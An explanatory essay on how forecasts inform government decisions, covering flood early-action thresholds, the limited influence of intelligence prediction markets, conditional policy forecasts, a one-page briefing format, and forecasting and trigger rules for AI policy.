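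How many false alarms an agency should accept depends on what it does in response to a warning. Suppose paying a household $40 before a flood does $15 more good than paying it afterwards. If no flood comes, the household still buys food with the money, but $10 of its value is lost because a family elsewhere needed it more. If the chance of a flood is p, paying early is better on average when 15p is greater than 10(1 − p), so p must be above 40%. If the agency instead spent the $40 on something with the same $15 benefit that was useful only in a flood, a false alarm would waste all $40, and the agency should wait until p is above about 73%.

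*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) offers a method for choosing actions that suit the time a warning allows and the risk of acting in vain. The two thresholds in Bangladesh were based on similar reasoning, since unnecessary phone calls cost much less than unnecessary payments.

Agencies also have to maintain forecasts, recipient lists and cash reserves in years without a flood. Anticipation Hub's *Beyond 'Does it work?'* says these system-wide costs remain poorly understood, including how often a scheme must pay out to break even. An evaluation of German humanitarian funding by GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, found clear benefits but often weak links between planning for early action and paying for it, which matters because reaching a forecast threshold provides only a warning unless funding is in place.

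Some officials may object to making payments automatic. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports a June panel discussion in which Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what followed. Forecast-based finance still relies on human judgement, but people make that judgement months earlier, when they choose the threshold. That seems reasonable for small cash payments. A false alarm would do far more harm if it triggered a lockdown, so officials would want to reconsider when the forecast reached the threshold.

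### Why have accurate forecasting tournaments had so little influence?

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Staff used points to trade shares in events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a given date. If a share pays one point when the event happens, a price of 0.6 implies a 60% probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited them. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

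*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) recounts this history and draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals. The agencies had also funded a forecasting competition. A team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock won it by identifying superforecasters and giving their answers more weight. The team's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

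The US intelligence community's prediction market may have been less impressive than its supporters believed. One study found that its probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those in traditional reports, equivalent to giving an event that happened a 71% chance instead of 60%. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes this conclusion, noting that analysts who write reports face much more pressure to account for their judgements than people trading points, so a direct comparison can't easily show why one method did better.

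Bureaucratic politics and decision-makers' lack of interest were probably bigger obstacles than accuracy. Samotin and colleagues identified bureaucratic politics as an obstacle in 60% of the interviews, a lack of interest among decision-makers in 56%, and doubts or ignorance about how well the forecasts worked in 48%. Difficulty of use and a lack of transparency each came up in only 8%. These percentages are rough, because the researchers took them from answers about how to make future programmes permanent, and many interviewees already had connections with forecasting projects.

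The interviews suggest why analysts had little reason to take part. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports, and a numerical record could expose people's mistakes. Tetlock made a similar point at Harvard, saying that when eminent experts give explicit probabilities, "The best they can do is tie", and they risk losing status if they are wrong.

Other interviewees thought the forecasts were irrelevant. One said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether something has a 20% or a 40% chance of happening. By the cost-loss rule, that difference changes the decision if the threshold for acting is 30%, but not if it is 5%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the Harvard audience that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

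*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, argues that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so a precise answer to someone else's question doesn't help them. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says a minister's staff would probably send back a briefing containing a raw percentage as too technical. He thinks forecasting is most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart and have to explain why.

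He now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which provides workshops for officials, so he has an interest in arguing that funders should spend less on platforms and research. He also gives no measurements showing that workshops improve decisions. But his account fits the American interviews, and finding a large disagreement is useful even before anyone knows who is right.

The British government had its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) considered it as a possible model for the United States. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Cosmic Bazaar began working with an American platform, INFER, in 2023 to compare forecasts. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the British platform's results weren't public, so outsiders couldn't judge its accuracy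 or influence. The former Treasury adviser writes that the UK has since closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar.

Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. This would add little more than a paragraph to each report, and 60% of interviewees were in favour. Others feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. Many thought a senior official who asked for the forecasts would achieve more. Tetlock expects AI systems to match the best human forecasters soon. If they do, good probabilities will be easy to get, but they will help decision-makers only if someone in government wants them.

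### What happens if we do X?

A minister choosing between policies needs a forecast for each one. Hughes and colleagues, for example, projected how full hospitals in the Manila region would be if health workers gave 200,000, 500,000 or a million booster vaccinations a month. For each rate, the researchers compared vaccinating all ages equally with giving priority to older people. Such comparisons take little extra work once a model exists, and the government can act on the results. In Victoria in 2020, a similar comparison of two reopening dates seems to have influenced the decision.

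Forecasts of what would happen under different policies are hard to check because only one policy is carried out. If the Philippines gives 500,000 boosters a month, nobody will find out whether the projection for a million was right. This also lets forecasters exaggerate without being proved wrong. Someone who wants schools to close can announce a 99% chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed if schools stay open. If the government believes this and closes the schools, no one can score the forecast.

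Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments choose policies in response to their circumstances. In a hypothetical example, half of all epidemics are severe, and closing schools halves the risk of overwhelmed hospitals.

| Epidemic | Risk if schools stay open | Risk if schools close |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 5% |

If a government closes schools only in severe epidemics, hospitals might be overwhelmed in 40% of the epidemics in which schools close and 10% of those in which they stay open. A forecaster who gives those two probabilities before anyone knows the epidemic's severity would be perfectly calibrated. But a minister who compares them would wrongly conclude that closing schools quadruples the risk.

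Choosing the policy at random solves both problems. The flood trial did this, so the researchers could compare villages paid early with similar villages paid late. No government would decide on a national lockdown at random, but it could sometimes vary the starting date of a milder measure between regions. Where random choice isn't possible, forecasters should say whether they are predicting what will happen when a government chooses a policy or estimating the policy's effect.

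### A one-page briefing

Many of the misreadings in the earlier cases began when someone passed on a number without its conditions. A one-page briefing could keep the number and its conditions together. The table shows two examples, one for the Omicron scenarios, based on what modellers and officials knew in mid-December 2021, and one for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey on AGI.

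| | Omicron in England, 16 December 2021 | AGI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many patients a day will hospitals admit at the peak if Plan B continues? | When will most of an expert panel agree that AGI exists? |
| Range | 3,000 to 10,000 across the scenarios, with no stated probability. There is an 80% to 90% chance of reaching 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. | 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. There is a 20% chance that it won't happen before 2100. |
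| Assumptions | Omicron is between 20% and 100% as severe as Delta and takes as long to pass from one person to the next. People behave as they have recently. | AGI outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The probabilities combine the experts' median answers to two questions. |
| What is left out | Any extra caution as cases rise, which could make a big difference. The economic and social costs of restrictions. | Progress since the experts answered in April and May. How dangerous AGI would be. How widely the experts disagree. |
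| Past accuracy | Projections for the next few weeks have generally been reliable. A longer-range scenario shown in October 2020 was already at least three times too high. | Nobody can score a date for AGI yet. Experts have recently underestimated AI's progress on tests, but were right to expect little effect on jobs and GDP. |
| What would change the forecast | Hospital data showing that Omicron is milder. Evidence that it spreads in shorter generations. A further drop in travel and shopping. | AI completing software projects that take people several weeks. AI doing most AI research. A long period without progress on such work. |

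The Omicron briefing would have shown ministers that the range depended on the assumed generation time, though it couldn't have corrected the modellers' mistake about that assumption. Ministers could also have seen that the only probability on the page applied to the end of December, not to the peak.

Nobody has tested this exact format. Its best-supported part is printing numbers beside probability phrases, which helps people understand them. A page like this takes little time to write if modellers already keep a record of their accuracy, but many don't. Officials may also ignore most of the page. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The Swift Centre's competition for forecast-based AI policy advice drew 29 submissions, which shows that people can write for that reader, but not that officials will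 use the advice.

### Which remedies work for AI?

Modellers and officials can work together on AI before any forecast comes true. Officials can explain what they have to decide, and forecasters can explain what they mean by AGI. But the most important data on AI belong to companies, whereas the British and Asian modellers could get most of their data from public health agencies. A government team would need access to those companies and enough expertise to question what they report.

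The one-page briefing also works for AI forecasts, although its entry on past accuracy will be nearly empty when the forecast is for a date decades away. Forecasting tournaments can provide some of that record by asking about the next year or two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. Conditional questions are also useful. For example, a government could ask how much a particular capability would be delayed if companies had to wait 90 days before using new models for research. But the government would probably impose the rule on every company at once, so it could not observe what would have happened without it.

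Automatic triggers need feedback most. A flood agency can apply a proposed threshold to 30 years of river records and count the false alarms and missed floods, though if floods come once in five years, the records will include only about six. A trigger for a worldwide AI pause can't be tested this way because there have been no AI catastrophes.

Until AI triggers have been tested, governments should use them only to start a review, as RAND advises, or for actions that would still have some value if the alarm proved false, such as sending in independent evaluators. Leading companies release new models every few months, so officials could also start building the missing record by noting whether each model would have set off a proposed trigger and whether it caused a serious incident in the six months after its release.
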